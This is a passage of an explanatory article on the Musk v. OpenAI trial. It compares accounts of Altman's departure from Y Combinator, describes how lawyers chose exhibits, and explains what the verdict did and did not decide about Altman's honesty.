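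Paul Graham, the Y Combinator co-founder, has publicly disputed the story several times. In a 2024 statement, which Daring Fireball reprinted in full, he wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive. By Graham's account, Jessica Livingston, his wife and co-founder, then told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," he wrote.

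Farrow and Marantz gave a different account, based on several Y Combinator founders and partners and on documents from the time. They reported that by 2018 some partners were frustrated enough to complain to Graham, and that he later told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham replied in April 2026 that he and his colleagues had not removed Altman. He recalled a partner telling him after the resignation that several of them had been unhappy. Graham said that Altman had told him all the partners were happy, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that every Y Combinator president tends to say this.

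Graham agrees that Livingston made Altman choose and that some partners disliked how he ran the firm. The two accounts differ on whether the partners' unhappiness was the reason Altman left.

Y Combinator's announcements suggest a messier departure than Graham described. In a May 2019 post, the firm wrote that Altman was becoming its chairman. A few months later it edited the post to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, then deleted that sentence. Plans can change for innocent reasons, but Graham does not mention the chairmanship in his statement. Neither the announcements nor Graham's statement confirms Sutskever's more specific charge that Altman lost his job there for pitting people against each other.

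Daring Fireball's John Gruber also pointed out that Graham kept denying the firing without ever calling Altman honest. Graham came a little closer later in April, when he wrote, "I don't think he's less honest than Elon," The Ringer reported. This is faint praise, and Gruber reckons Graham may have billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI.

Toner repeated the allegation about Y Combinator on a podcast in 2024, but she may not be an independent source for it. She had received the memo, and newspapers had already reported a version of the story.

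Altman has denied in depositions that Y Combinator fired him. His denial is first-hand, but he has the most to lose. The only other known sworn evidence is an accusation that was third-hand at best. The unsworn statements from Graham and Y Combinator's partners are more informative than either piece of sworn evidence, because those people were there and disagree on a specific point.

### How lawyers chose the exhibits

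Before a trial, each side generally hands over only what the other side requests. At Sutskever's deposition, Molo complained about the missing Brockman memo. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, answered that Musk's team had known about it and had not asked for it, which Molo disputed. Eddy then objected that Musk's lawyers had given Sutskever copies of exhibits with passages highlighted. Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals.

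In court, each side chose documents to suit its argument. OpenAI's lawyers picked messages suggesting that Musk had tried to poach OpenAI staff before he left the board and that Zilis kept him informed afterwards, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk's lawyers looked for signs that Altman and Brockman wanted to make money for themselves.

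A lawyer's mistake could also change what the jury heard. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reported that Musk's team failed to object to a document during his cross-examination on 30 April. This made it possible to introduce potentially damaging evidence about his $97.4 billion proposal to acquire OpenAI.

A trial has an advantage over ordinary leaks because each side looks for what the other would rather hide, as Musk's lawyers did with Brockman's journal. It is less useful on subjects that neither side wanted to raise. An event may be missing from the exhibits simply because no lawyer needed it.

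### Newspaper articles in court

When Molo raised the *New Yorker* article with Altman, OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge "quickly shut it down," according to Tech Brew. She may have been applying the hearsay rule, or she may have heard enough about people who distrusted Altman.

Neither reason affects whether the article was accurate. Jurors could not watch a lawyer question Farrow and Marantz about it, let alone the sources to whom the two reporters had promised anonymity.

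Molo did ask about some older allegations. He said that colleagues at Loopt, the location-sharing start-up Altman ran before Y Combinator, had twice tried to remove Altman for "deceptive behavior", The Ringer reported. He also alleged that Altman had lied about how many people used Loopt each day, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

Molo's questions about Loopt did not corroborate the claims. Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

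Musk could rely on The Information's 2022 report about Microsoft's planned investment because the point was how he had reacted to it. The report also proved correct when Microsoft made the investment in 2023.

Musk sent Altman his "bait and switch" message about the article in October 2022. That was after the cut-offs for both of his main claims, so the date supported his argument that he had sued in time.

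A document from the time can establish what a person wrote, but readers may still have to rely on his later testimony for why he wrote it. Nobody disputes that Altman replied to Musk, "I agree this feels bad." The reply reads like an admission, but Altman testified that he was only trying to calm Musk down. Daily Journal reported that he went on to offer Musk equity, which Molo called a bribe.

### Why the verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest

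During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law. The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, which depended on what he knew and when. A juror could vote that way whether they thought Altman was a habitual liar or believed everything he said. Even a juror who was certain that Altman had deceived Musk could conclude that Musk should have realised it before August 2021.

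A decision on the claims themselves might have revealed little more about Altman's honesty. The Ringer reported that the lawyers expected the jury to consider, among other questions, whether anyone had communicated "an intention to impose an enforceable obligation" regarding Musk's donations. Altman and Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, testified that they did not recall Musk attaching special conditions to the money, according to WIRED. Jurors could have rejected the trust claim on Teller's evidence without deciding whether Altman misled his board in 2023.

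### Claims the trial never tested

The trial did not examine whether OpenAI's founders were right to fear advanced AI. Jurors heard that the founders had this fear, which helped to explain what they did. But after Musk testified that AI might kill everyone, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "Issues of extinction are excluded," The Information reported.

Most of Hao's argument in *Empire of AI* also lay outside the lawsuit. She wrote that "this is not a corporate book". *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) described how she extends her comparison with colonial empires to OpenAI's utopian promises, which she thinks the company uses to justify its rapid growth. She reported from half a dozen countries. Besides the workers in Kenya and the campaigners in Chile, she wrote about a refugee in Colombia who labelled training data for pennies and activists in Uruguay who opposed a data centre.

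Neither side had a reason to call these people as witnesses on Musk's claims, so their absence from the record does not weaken Hao's reporting. The founders' emails do not make her reporting from Kenya or Chile more reliable either, because she gathered it from different people and in a different way. Testing that reporting would require contractors' pay records, data-centre agreements and measurements of water use.

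The trial came closer to Hao's argument about the pursuit of scale. Altman testified that OpenAI's success at the video game Dota 2 in 2017 persuaded the founders that they needed far more money for computing, according to The Mendocino Voice. Molo argued that a nonprofit could have raised it from donors and pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. They were arguing about who should have paid for OpenAI's growth, while Hao objects to the growth itself and the harm it does to other people. Neither side had any interest in putting her objection to the jury.
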